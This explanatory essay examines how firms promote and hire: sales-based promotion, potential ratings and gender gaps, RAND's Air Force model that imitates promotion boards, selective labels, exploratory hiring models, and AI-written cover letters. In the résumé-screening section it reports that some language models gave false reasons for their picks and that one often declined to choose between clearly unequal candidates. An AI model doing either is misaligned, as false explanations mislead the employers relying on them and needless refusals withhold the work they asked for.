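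Benson and colleagues list several reasons why promotion may work better than larger commissions. People value a title they can put on a CV. Large pay differences between people doing the same job can cause resentment. And if everyone knows that sales decide promotions, candidates gain less from flattering the boss, and the boss has less room to favour friends.

Passing over a top seller seems to have a downside. Benson and colleagues studied salespeople who saw a teammate with lower sales get promoted. A year later, these salespeople were 23 percentage points less likely to be at the firm than people with similar sales and the same team ranking who had not outsold the person promoted on their team. Those who stayed also sold less for the first three months, though this effect was gone by six months.

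Some firms also seemed to weigh the quality of their managers against the motivation of their sellers. A bad manager does more damage in a large team, and the link between sales and promotion was almost 30% weaker in firms whose teams were twice as large on average. Firms that paid a larger share of salaries as commissions and bonuses had less need to use promotion as a reward, and they also gave sales less weight when promoting. These patterns are consistent with a deliberate choice, but firms with large teams may just have had better personnel departments.

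The motivation would have to be strong to justify the cost. Suppose a salesperson would sell $100,000 a month under the manager the firm now promotes and $130,000 under the best predicted manager. The current rule breaks even only if the hope of promotion and the satisfaction of seeing sales rewarded raise sales by about 30%. An average salesperson had less than a 3% chance of promotion in a year, which seems too small to motivate such a large increase. The leading seller in each team had a much better chance, and losing such people is expensive, so the rule could still make sense for some firms.

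Benson and colleagues do not conclude that the firms were making a mistake, and their data couldn't establish that. The salespeople knew that sales helped them win promotion, and nobody observed how hard they would have worked under another rule. The records also don't include who turned down a promotion or how profitable each sale was. A company with many branches could learn more by changing the promotion rule in a random half of them and comparing total sales over several years.

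The study makes it hard to defend sales as a proxy for managerial ability, whatever their value as an incentive. A firm that uses promotion both to choose managers and to reward sellers has two goals, which Boettger and Greer argued was also true of many organisations that Kerr had criticised. The firm may be able to separate these goals by giving top sellers more money or a grander title without making them managers. But the firms in the study already paid large commissions and still promoted their top sellers.

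### Rating potential separately

Many large employers try to avoid the Peter Principle by asking supervisors to rate *potential* as well as performance. A popular tool is the *nine-box grid*, which sorts people into low, medium and high on each rating. A firm can then distinguish an excellent salesperson with little promise as a manager from a good salesperson with more. But to rate potential, supervisors must judge someone in a job that person has never done. Shue (2022), in slides for a talk on *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, calls potential "fundamentally imagined and subjective".

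*Promotion Decisions and the Adoption of Explicit Potential Assessment* (Grabner, Künneke and Moers, 2025) examines the effects of introducing the grid at an international accounting and consulting firm in 2013. Before then, a committee gave each employee a performance rating from 1 to 5 and discussed potential without scoring it. Under the new system, supervisors also filled in a questionnaire about each person's aspiration, engagement and ability, and the committee agreed on a potential rating from 1 to 3. The data cover 3,618 employees from 2010 to 2015.

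The firm used the new ratings as it had intended, and they soon influenced promotions more than the performance ratings did. But the average performance rating of newly promoted people in their first year in the new job fell from 3.61 under the old system to 3.41 under the new one.

A stricter committee or a bad year could have produced the same fall, so Grabner and colleagues made several comparisons. The ratings of promoted staff fell by more than those of colleagues who stayed in the same job, and by more than those of newly promoted assistants, the most junior staff, whom the firm did not rate for potential. The researchers then used the method from the sales study to estimate how well people did when they owed their promotion mainly to a year with many openings. These people averaged about 3.3 under both systems, so the advantage of the firm's own choices over them shrank from 0.3 points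 to 0.1. This last comparison is too imprecise to prove much, but it agrees with the others.

The potential ratings may have been the problem. A higher potential rating went with better performance the next year among people who stayed in the same job. The link was weaker among people who were promoted, for whom the rating was supposed to be useful, and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two groups could also have been due to chance, so these results don't establish that the ratings worked for one group and failed for the other.

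Performance ratings from before promotion predicted how well people would do afterward, though less well than they predicted performance in the same job. The sales firms had the opposite result. A senior consultant's work may be more like a junior consultant's than managing a sales team is like selling. The same kind of committee also rated people before and after promotion, so a good reputation could have raised their later ratings. The finding from sales doesn't show that current performance is a bad guide to promotion in other jobs.

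The accuracy of potential ratings seems to have depended on which supervisor gave them. Some supervisors gave all their staff similar performance ratings, perhaps to avoid conflict, while others made sharper distinctions. The second group's potential ratings better predicted performance after promotion, although the evidence that they predicted it at all is significant only at the 10% level. After the new system arrived, the first-year ratings of people promoted from these supervisors' teams fell by 0.11 points, compared with 0.33 points for people promoted from the other teams. The number of people a supervisor had to rate made no clear difference.

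### Who gets credit for potential

A rating that relies on a supervisor's imagination is also more open to prejudice. A draft of *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2021) examined nine-box ratings of about 30,000 management-track employees at a large retail chain. On average, women had higher performance ratings than men but lower potential ratings. The later *Supplemental Appendix* (2025) shows how much this could matter. The table gives three of the boxes, with the proportion of men and women in each and their yearly chance of promotion.

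| Performance and potential | Men in this box | Women in this box | Men's chance of promotion | Women's chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High performance, medium potential | 10% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| Medium performance, medium potential | 23% | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| High performance, low potential | 12% | 16% | 8% | 6% |

Excellent performers with a low potential rating were much less likely to be promoted than average performers with a medium one, and more women than men were in the first group. Overall, 12.6% of men and 11.0% of women were promoted each year. Differences in potential ratings account for 0.9 percentage points of this 1.6-point gap. Women's better performance ratings would have narrowed it slightly.

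The gap in potential ratings could reflect a real difference in promise as managers rather than bias, so Benson and colleagues looked at the workers' later performance. Women later earned slightly higher performance ratings than men who had started with the same performance and potential ratings, but supervisors again rated the women's potential lower. In a smaller group of 1,062 workers with sales records, women also sold more relative to their targets.

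These results count strongly against the idea that supervisors were just predicting future performance. They are weaker evidence about performance in management, because most of the people were still in the same job a year later, and good sellers can be poor managers, as the 131 sales firms showed. The 2021 draft reports that women also outperformed men among those who only just won promotion. In the 2025 appendix, promotion slightly raised the later performance ratings of such women and slightly lowered those of such men, but neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero.

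Women were less likely than men to quit, as Somers notes in an article for MIT Sloan, and their managers generally knew it, so an expectation that women would leave is unlikely to explain their lower potential ratings. Being expected to stay may instead have counted against them. Employees whom managers considered likely to leave had higher potential ratings, perhaps because managers used high ratings to persuade them to stay. Allowing for managers' expectations about who would leave reduces the gender gap in potential ratings by 12–14%. If managers do use the rating in this way, it partly measures how worried the firm is about losing someone.

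Supervisors may also mistake enthusiasm for potential. In a study quoted in a National Affairs research roundup, researchers examined selection for high-potential programmes among 796 people in a real talent review, and showed videos of trained actors to 1,366 people in an experiment. They concluded that people interpret passion differently in men and women, in a way that gives men an advantage.

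A firm can test its ratings of employees' potential by recording them and comparing them with performance after promotion, separately for each supervisor and for men and women. The accounting and consulting firm had the records to do this but gave the same weight to ratings from careful and careless supervisors. Grabner and colleagues doubt that giving less weight to the careless ones would help, because supervisors who knew their ratings counted for less would have even less reason to rate carefully. They suggest showing supervisors the harm that inaccurate ratings do, training them and giving them enough time to assess their staff, though nobody has tested whether this would make the ratings more accurate.

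## Models trained to imitate past hiring and promotion decisions

An employer that has recorded thousands of promotion decisions can train a model on them to score new candidates roughly as the earlier judges would have. The training label is the past decision and includes nothing the person did afterwards. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, built such a model for the US Air Force and called it the Personnel Records Scoring System, or PReSS.

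### From performance reports to a score

The Air Force chooses its lieutenant colonels and colonels through promotion boards, panels of senior officers who read each candidate's records. According to *How the U.S. Air Force Can Incorporate New Data Technologies* (Schulker, Walsh and colleagues, 2022), these reviews take so much work that the service reserves them for decisions such as promotion, command and places in military education.

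David Schulker of RAND explained in a Federal News Network interview, *Air Force finds algorithm can help predict an officer's future performance*, that the performance reports boards read had only text and no rating scales. Each bullet point has to fit on one line, so writers use acronyms and drop letters from words. But the vocabulary is strict, and each generation of officers teaches the next which phrases to keep for the best people. Some of the most important phrases appear in the *push statement*, where the writer recommends the officer's next job. Recommending a job in a more senior organisation is stronger praise, and a recommendation for the Joint Staff is about the strongest a writer can give.

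*Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* (Schulker, Lim and colleagues, 2021) describes the first prototype, which RAND built as an in-house experiment. RAND needed a large sample of reports and a label showing which ones described the best officers. For the label, it used the decisions of the boards that had chosen lieutenant colonels and colonels.

Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, describe the simplest form of the method, which has four steps:

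1. Split the text of the reports into individual terms.
2. List which terms each officer's record contains.
3. Fit a model that predicts the board's past decision from those terms.
4. Use the model to produce something a decision-maker can read, such as a score, or a summary of the statements that count most for and against the officer.

The model in the third step can be linear, adding up points like the AMS algorithm. In an invented example, every officer starts at −1.5 points. "Joint Staff" adds 2.0, "my best major" adds 1.2 and "needs more time" subtracts 0.9, and the model predicts promotion for any total above zero. An officer whose record contains "Joint Staff" and "my best major" scores 1.7, so the model predicts promotion. An officer with "Joint Staff" and "needs more time" scores −0.4, so it doesn't. Anyone can see that "needs more time" made the difference, because the second officer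 would score 0.5 without it.

RAND used the method to predict promotions to lieutenant colonel and colonel, and also the scores that another board gave to candidates for military education. The linear models did about as well as deep learning, which can also learn from the order and context of words. The writers had expressed their opinions in a small set of stock phrases, so order and context added little. Deep learning might have a larger advantage at a company whose managers write freely.

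In *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers* (2025), Hyde, Lim and colleagues extended the system to senior enlisted staff and added structured data from personnel files. Text or structured data alone could predict careers, but a model that combined them predicted best. Some features were associated with promotion throughout a career, while others became more or less important with seniority. Hyde and colleagues report higher accuracy than before on stricter measures, and advised the Air Force to put the system into operation.

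### Accurate about what?

Schulker and colleagues report "high levels of accuracy" for even the simple models. This is less impressive if the boards' decisions were easy to predict. For example, if a board promotes 70% of candidates, a model that predicts promotion for everyone is right 70% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time makes a third as many errors.

A more serious problem is that accuracy here means agreement with past boards. RAND's summary of the 2021 prototype states that it accurately predicted an officer's "performance quality", and the interview's headline presented it as a forecast of future performance. But in the interview, Schulker described the narrower aim of scoring a record the way a human judge would.

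That score indicates a good officer only if several steps go right. The officer does a job, a superior judges how well, the superior puts that judgment into the approved phrases, and the board reads them and decides. PReSS learns only the last step. If a superior overrates a friend and recommends him for the Joint Staff, the board may well promote him, and a model that predicted this promotion is scored as correct.

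RAND found it encouraging that the model had picked out phrases any senior officer would recognise. This is good evidence that the model learned the coded language of performance reports, but it can't show that this language identifies people who will make good colonels. Air Force staff and others in the military may not agree on whether it does. The 19 promotion board members interviewed by GAO, the congressional watchdog, thought that performance reports gave them enough information to choose whom to promote. Some of the 31 active-duty officers it interviewed thought that misused or overused narrative could hide where an officer needed to improve.

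Hyde and colleagues suggest using PReSS as an "objective benchmark" for human raters' decisions. It is objective in that it always gives the same record the same score. When a board disagrees with it, the Air Force learns that the board departed from past practice but must still find out whether that was a mistake.

RAND has also built models for the Air Force with labels closer to the goal. One project predicted whether recruits would finish initial training, complete their first term and re-enlist, and then assigned each recruit to the specialty with the best forecast. According to the 2022 report by Schulker and colleagues, this raised the average predicted chance of completing a first term from 67% to 72%. For 25,000 recruits, that would mean 1,250 fewer early departures. The true gain is probably smaller, because choosing the highest forecast for each recruit tends to favor overestimates.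 But the Air Force could at least compare these forecasts with what recruits later did.

Even a model with a good label might not improve anything. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that adopting a predictive model is a policy change, which institutions should test by its effect on outcomes. The Air Force could test PReSS by giving its scores to randomly selected boards and comparing the later performance of officers promoted by boards with and without the scores.

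### Why a copy can be better than the original

One advantage of imitation is that a model can judge better than the people it copies. Suppose a judge's rating of an officer is the sum of three independent parts: the officer's true ability, with variance 1; an error that all judges share, such as too much respect for headquarters jobs, with variance 0.5; and an error peculiar to that judge on that day, with variance 1. The correlation between one judge's rating and true ability is then 1/√2.5, or 0.63.

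A model trained on thousands of ratings by different judges can't learn the third part, because nothing in an officer's record predicts whether the judge will be tired or in a bad mood. At best it learns the sum of the other two, and the correlation rises to 1/√1.5, or 0.82. If the Air Force took the top scorer among 100 officers, that officer's expected ability would be 2.05 with the model and 1.59 with a single judge.

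The correlation can't rise above 0.82, however many decisions the model learns from, because every judge makes the shared error. The gain is also smaller when the model is compared with a panel, since three judges who averaged their ratings would reach 0.74. The calculation overstates the model's accuracy by assuming that an officer's written record contains everything a judge can see about ability.

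There is decent evidence that human judgement leaves room for such gains. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a survey of research in which Hastie and Dawes concluded that expert judgement is "virtually never better than a mechanical judgment rule". It also cites a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. Judgements made that quickly must contain a good deal of noise.

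A model is also fast. Schulker pointed out in the interview that the Air Force used to read performance reports closely only when a lot depended on them, whereas a model could score everyone every year. If a board overlooked a good record, the model could also flag it for a second look. This seems the safest use of an imitation, since a model of past panels can catch an obvious candidate whom a tired panel has missed. But it can't flag a good officer whom every earlier board would have missed too.

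### RAND's advice on safe use

In *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management*, Schulker, Walsh and colleagues (2024) advise the Air Force to use such a system only after testing that it is accurate, fair and explainable, and to publish acceptable limits for each. They also recommend controlling the importance of the decisions the model is used for and its influence over them. The Air Force could start with limited cases and gradually increase either. Their first priority is software that summarises records for decision-makers, which gives the model little direct influence even when the decision is important. A companion volume, RAND's *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management*, applies a safety framework to systems for promotion and education boards.

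This advice is sensible, but if the accuracy test treats past boards' decisions as the correct answers, a model that copies the boards' shared errors will pass.

Hyde and colleagues at RAND also suggest exploring whether the system could give personnel automated feedback. This could make the errors worse. Officers would benefit from knowing what holds back their careers, but an officer who learned that "Joint Staff" was worth two points could also ask a superior to include the phrase.

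By May 2026 the Air Force was experimenting with automation in its officer promotion boards. Its senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, said it was "not letting AI pick" officers, only automating background work so that people could see the relevant facts more easily (Military Times, *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards*, 2026).

The Army went further in autumn 2025, when it announced that an AI system would help remove uncompetitive candidates before a board met. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quoted Colonel Tom Malejko of the Army's personnel command as saying that this was "not about replacing people" and would let board members concentrate on the strongest candidates. The system addresses a real problem, which Task & Purpose reported from Major General Hope Rampy, who leads that command. She said that boards for enlisted soldiers had to score thousands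 of records, including those of people with no chance of promotion.

A computer check that removes soldiers who don't meet the formal requirements does little harm. But if a screen trained on earlier boards' decisions removed soldiers, the current board would never see their records and couldn't disagree.

### Nobody sees how the rejected would have done

An employer can see how people perform after it hires or promotes them, but not how the people it turned down would have performed in the same job. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes the records contain.

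Suppose a board considers 100 majors. Forty have "Joint Staff" in their reports, and the board promotes exactly those 40. A model trained on these decisions learns to predict promotion from that phrase, and it reproduces every decision. Of the 40 new lieutenant colonels, 30 do well.

The records are consistent with very different facts about the other 60 majors. The table gives two possibilities.

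| | If the board chose well | If the board chose badly |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted majors who did well | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Rejected majors who would have done well | 12 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Success rate of the board's choices | 75% | 75% |
| Expected success rate from drawing lots | 42% | 84% |
| Model's agreement with the board | 100% | 100% |

In the second case, the Air Force would have done better to promote officers at random. But the reports, the decisions and the later performance of the promoted officers are the same in both cases, so the model is also the same. The Air Force therefore cannot use any test on these records to find out which case it is in.

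Changing the training label to later performance would help only a little, because the model would then learn from the 40 promoted officers. All of them have the phrase, so the model would learn nothing about how people without it perform.

The Air Force already has a version of this problem with its aptitude tests. In a 2022 report, Schulker and colleagues explain that demanding jobs require a high minimum score, so success can be observed only among people with high scores. Among them, the link between score and success may be weak or even negative. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the test is useless and drop it, although it may be effective at keeping out people who would fail.

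That report's remedy is to vary the minimum score occasionally and see what happens. In the promotion example, the board could promote ten of the 60 rejected majors at random. About two of the ten would succeed if the board had chosen well, and about nine if it had chosen badly. If the board took six or more successes as a sign that it had chosen badly, it would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Smaller differences would take many more promotions to detect. A service may reasonably hesitate to experiment with who commands its units, so it would be easier to start with lower-stakes decisions, such as whom to interview.

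### Hiring and the case for exploration

St George's Medical School in London used an algorithm, trained on the school's earlier decisions, to help with admissions. The algorithm had learned to screen out women and ethnic minorities, and the school withdrew it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives this as an early example of a model that learned something its users did not intend.

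Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known case. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had abandoned a résumé-screening program that was biased against women. The program marked down résumés that contained the word "women", as in "captain of women's crew team". A model can learn this kind of bias without data on applicants' sex. If a firm has hired 20% of its male applicants and 10% of equally good female ones, any word that women use more often will be associated with fewer job offers, and a model that predicts offers will subtract points for it. The same thing can happen with any model that learns from similarly biased decisions.

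Li and colleagues provide much better evidence on what screening models can do. They studied a Fortune 500 company that was hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The data covered nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months, according to Somers. The firm rejected about 95% at the résumé stage, interviewed the remaining 4,500 or so, and hired about 10% of them, or roughly 450 people.

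The researchers built two models that predicted whether an applicant would get and accept a job offer *if interviewed*. The first was a conventional model that picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance. The second also included *exploration*, which means choosing some applicants partly to learn how people like them turn out. It ranked applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chance, so if two had the same predicted chance, the one with the more uncertain prediction ranked higher.

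Suppose the firm has interviewed 1,000 applicants from well-known universities and hired 300 (30%), and has interviewed 20 from little-known colleges and hired five (25%). The conventional model keeps selecting the first group, so the firm never learns whether 25% was right. But with only 20 interviews, the standard error of the second rate is about 10 percentage points, against 1.4 for the first. If the exploring model adds one standard error to each rate, the second group's rises to 35% and the first group's to 31%, so the model selects the second group.

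The model then learns from the result. If the firm interviews 100 more people from the little-known colleges and hires 20, the colleges' hiring rate falls to 21% and the optimistic estimate to about 25%, so the model returns to the well-known universities. The firm has made about ten fewer hires than if it had interviewed those 100 people from the well-known universities. If it hires 40 of the 100, the rate rises to 38%, and the firm has found a good source of staff it would otherwise have ignored.

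The table shows the main results in the actual company.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share eventually hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

Both models chose applicants who were far more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose, and both chose more women. The conventional model more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The hiring rate was five points lower with the exploring model than with the conventional one, a small drop given how much both improved on the recruiters. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, it still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

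The models' hiring rates are estimates, since the firm never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues inferred these applicants' chances from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This could mislead if recruiters had seen something promising in the interviewed applicants that the data didn't record, so the researchers made two further checks.

The first comparison covered only people whom the firm had interviewed. Those with high model scores were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores. How much a human recruiter would have favoured an applicant was almost unrelated to whether the firm hired that person, and if anything the relationship was negative.

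The second check relied on the firm's random assignment of applicants to résumé screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. If strict screeners could spot hidden talent, the applicants they passed should have done better at interview, but they did no better. The method resembles Benson and colleagues' study of salespeople who only just won promotion. The result suggests that the recruiters had little information about applicants that the models lacked.

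These results limit the argument that a model imitating recruiters can outperform them by removing noise from their decisions. Averaging helps only if the judges agree on something true, and these recruiters' preferences contained little information about who would succeed. For the small group of employees with later records, Li and colleagues also trained a model to mimic the recruiters. Its scores tracked job performance ratings and promotions less well than those of the models that predicted hiring. The group's size makes this result only suggestive, but it is the closest thing in the study to a direct test of imitation.

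The better models also depended on human judgement, because their label was whether a candidate was hired after an interview, which depends on what the interviewers thought. If the interviewers undervalue people from little-known colleges, a model that explores will correct the recruiters' neglect of these people by selecting more of them for interviews. But when the firm turns them down, the model will learn the interviewers' prejudice and rate them as poor candidates.

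Exploration may be most valuable when the labour market changes. The working-paper version of *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) found that exploring models learned more effectively about simulated changes in applicants' chances. But this was all simulated on past records, and the researchers could update their models only with applicants the firm had actually interviewed. A firm that used the exploring model would get results for everyone it chose, and applicants might also start to tailor their résumés to the model.

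### Does the model predict something else?

An employer without such rich data can at least check whether its model is predicting the wrong thing. Coston proposes a test of *discriminant validity*, the part of construct validity that requires a measure not to pick up something else. For example, a depression questionnaire should not mainly detect anxiety, even though the two often occur together.

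The analyst first names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as later grades for a law school applicant, and one that the model should not be predicting, such as race. Some link with race is to be expected if past inequality has affected grades, so the test asks only whether the model predicts the acceptable outcomes *better*. It works as follows:

1. Rescale the model's score separately for each outcome, so that it becomes a well-calibrated forecast of that outcome.
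2. Measure each forecast's error for each person. One common measure, the *log loss*, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If something happens after a 90% forecast, the loss is 0.11. If it doesn't, the loss is 2.30.
3. Rank the losses for each person, and test whether the unacceptable outcome tends to have a larger loss than the others.

A model that passes has shown that it predicts the acceptable outcomes better. Failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

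Coston tried this on a model that used law school applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but failed badly for race. For 91% of students, it predicted whether they were white better than it predicted any of the three acceptable outcomes.

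Coston also tested a model with *adversarial training*, which tries to remove information about race from the model. The correlation between the model's scores and race fell from 0.39 to 0.10, below the scores' correlations with all three acceptable outcomes. This model would have passed a simple comparison of correlations, but it failed Coston's test too.

The test used for both results can make a model appear to predict race better than first-year grades simply because 93% of students in these data were white. A model that gives everyone the same score is useless for telling students apart, but after rescaling it forecasts a 93% chance that each student is white and a 50% chance that each has above-median grades. For a white student, the loss is 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades, so by this test the model predicts race better than grades for 93% of students. Coston rescales the scores to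 keep differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison, but the rescaling does not remove this distortion.

Other evidence also counts against the first model. In a random pair of one white and one non-white student, the white student has the higher score about 89% of the time. In a random pair of one student with above-median first-year grades and one with below-median grades, the student with the better grades has the higher score only 63% of the time. These figures don't depend on how many students were white, so the model seems to separate students by race better than by grades. The case against the model with adversarial training is much weaker, and its failure could be mostly due to the 93%. A better test might measure how much each forecast improves on predicting the average for everyone.

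The same caution applies to Coston's second example, COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The test could not establish that the score predicted re-arrest within two years better than it predicted being under 25. The result for race narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0255, with 0.025 required). These data also have selective labels, because they include only defendants who had an opportunity to reoffend, but a court also needs scores for defendants it might detain.

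The Air Force could run an improved version of the test on a system like PReSS by checking whether the scores predict an officer's past headquarters assignments better than they predict later performance. It would still need to include a few officers whom the model would have rejected, because otherwise it would measure later performance only among people with high scores.

### Résumé tests with a known right answer

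Many employers now compare résumés with a general-purpose language model instead of training their own. Such a model has not learned from that firm's past choices, but what it has learned to look for is unclear. Researchers have often judged these models by whether they agree with human raters or pick people whom a firm hired before, which repeats the problem of treating past decisions as the correct answers.

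Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this by building pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better by design. They collected 186 job advertisements and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. They generated a résumé that met exactly the requirements, then removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added one, two or three preferred ones to make a stronger candidate. A good screener should always choose the candidate who has all of the other's qualifications and more.

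They also made pairs with identical qualifications, worded differently and with signs of a different race or sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association. For these pairs, the right response was to decline to choose. The table shows how often five of the nine models they tested were right. The first two columns average over all the jobs, and the last covers software engineering.

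| Model | Better candidate has one more qualification | Better candidate has three more | Equal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 98% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 96% |

The results for equal and unequal pairs need to be read together. Llama 3.3 70B does very well on equal pairs, but mostly because it often chooses neither candidate, even when one is clearly better. A program that never chose anyone would score 100% in the last column and zero in the other two.

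Declining to choose was also the most common error overall. On unequal pairs, the typical model declined to choose in 93% of its mistakes and picked the weaker candidate in the other 7%. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore picked the weaker candidate in fewer than one in 100 of the hardest pairs. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its errors. Declining is the safer mistake if a person then reviews the pair, though a firm that receives thousands of similar applications may have to review many of them by hand.

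Many commercial systems have to produce a ranking, so they don't allow refusals. When Castleman and colleagues forced the models to choose between equal candidates, several favoured women and Black candidates, and white men had the lowest selection rates. GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Earlier studies had found bias against these groups, so developers may have overcorrected. Some models also gave false reasons for their choices, such as better formatting when the formatting was much the same.

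The larger and newer models generally did better, and all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. Whenever an employer changes models, it can apply the method again by generating new pairs from its own job advertisements.

The pairs are easier than most real decisions, however. Usually each of two good candidates has something the other lacks, so there is no right answer to check against. The test also assumes that the advertisement is right about what the job requires. If an employer asks for a degree that makes no difference to the work, a screener is still marked correct for preferring the graduate. The résumés were also tidy. When the researchers repeated the test with real résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by about nine percentage points on average, although Claude Sonnet 4 still chose the better candidate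 92% of the time.

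## Application letters once applicants can use AI

Castleman and colleagues wrote their own test résumés so that they would know which candidate was better. Real applicants write to get the job, and since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 they have been able to have a language model do much of the writing. This is a particular problem for cover letters, which employers valued partly as evidence of an applicant's effort.

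### Why a tailored letter carried information

A letter that responds to the details of one job takes time to write. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how an act that requires time, effort or money can reveal something about the people who choose it, as long as it requires more from some people than from others.

Suppose 40 people apply for a small programming job, and ten of them would do it well. Getting the job is worth $80 to an applicant. A good programmer quickly sees what the employer needs, so writing a tailored letter takes $4 worth of her time, compared with $12 for a weaker programmer. The employer picks at random among the applicants who send tailored letters.

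If only the ten good programmers tailor their letters, each has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the job. That chance is worth $8, more than the $4 the letter costs. A weaker programmer who also tailored his letter would have a 1 in 11 chance, worth $7.27. Tailoring would cost him $12, so he sends a standard letter. The employer therefore always hires a good programmer, even if the letters contain nothing about programming ability.

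Now an AI tool writes a tailored letter for ten cents. All 40 applicants use it, so each has a 2.5% chance of the job, and the employer hires a good programmer only a quarter of the time. Reading the letters more carefully won't help, because good and weaker programmers now send the same ones. Tailored letters worked as a signal because they cost weaker programmers more. If AI had cut the cost to $1 for good programmers and $9 for weaker ones, the weaker ones would still have sent standard letters.

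The same reasoning applies to people who want a particular job more and so will spend longer on the letter. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter* describes letters as signals of both quality and interest.

### What happened on a freelance platform

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this change on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes Galdin saying that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. The paper's data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024.

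To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the details of the post and understood the task. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. If a proposal was almost identical to another by the same worker, they set its five tailoring scores to zero. They scaled the total to run from 0 to 18.

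Before ChatGPT, applicants took about a minute and a half on average between opening a job post and applying. The same applicant's proposals usually scored higher when they spent longer. The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the months after late March 2024. All these figures are observational and come from the platform's records.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
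| Average score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that improved the chance of being hired as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance that a hired worker finished the job with five stars, per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | 0.0 percentage points |

Employers had good reason to pay less attention to the proposals, since a high score no longer predicted good work. The later estimate rests on only 1,659 hires, but it is precise enough to rule out anything close to the old relationship. The time an applicant spent on a proposal still predicted five-star work nearly as well as before, but employers can't see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposals. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, which scored 11.9 on average, those that took longer scored lower.

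Cui, Dias and Ye's *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) looks more closely at that tool's April 2023 launch. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The study covers 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. It measures tailoring more simply, by the word overlap between the letter and the job post, with more weight on unusual words.

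Using the tool raised this measure by 1.3 standard deviations. Access to it helped people who had written the most generic letters the most. After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and its link with getting the job disappeared. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the platform's tool may not be responsible for the whole fall.

Applicants who tailored their letters without the tool also benefited less from the effort because others were using it. The link between tailoring and replies fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers couldn't reliably tell the two kinds apart, so they trusted both less.

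### Who gets hired, according to a model

Nobody tested the applicants' ability, so these records can't show directly whether weaker programmers got more of the jobs. Galdin and Silbert built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market, inferring each worker's ability and costs from the price they asked and the time they spent applying. They then simulated the same market with letters that carry no information.

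In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Without informative letters, employers give more weight to price, and able workers tend to ask for higher wages because their costs are somewhat higher. Average wages fall by 5%. Employers gain by less than 1%, because lower wages make up for weaker workers.

Cui and colleagues observed no change in wages, in the share of jobs filled or in the share completed during the first months after the tool's launch. This is a reason not to treat the model's 19% as a measurement of what AI has done. It doesn't refute the model, which describes a market where letters are useless. In those months letters had lost only about half their influence on replies, and employers had begun to rely more on workers' past ratings. Over the longer period, the average winning price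 in Galdin and Silbert's records did fall by about 5%, from $113 to $108, but the number of applications per job also more than doubled, which could have lowered prices by itself.

### When AI makes applicants easier to tell apart

AI can make application letters more or less informative, depending on whether it improves experts' letters or novices' letters more. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) derives this result formally. Suppose an expert's letter would earn 8 out of 15 without AI and a novice's would earn 4. If AI adds 1 point for the expert and 3 for the novice, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2, and noise in the scores will hide it more often. If AI instead adds 4 points for the expert and 1 for the novice, the gap grows to 7.

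In one experiment, 343 people wrote job applications or start-up pitches, and 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged them. Each writer produced one pitch in a field they knew and one in a field they didn't, and could then use ChatGPT to improve both. The evaluators estimated whether each writer had real experience.

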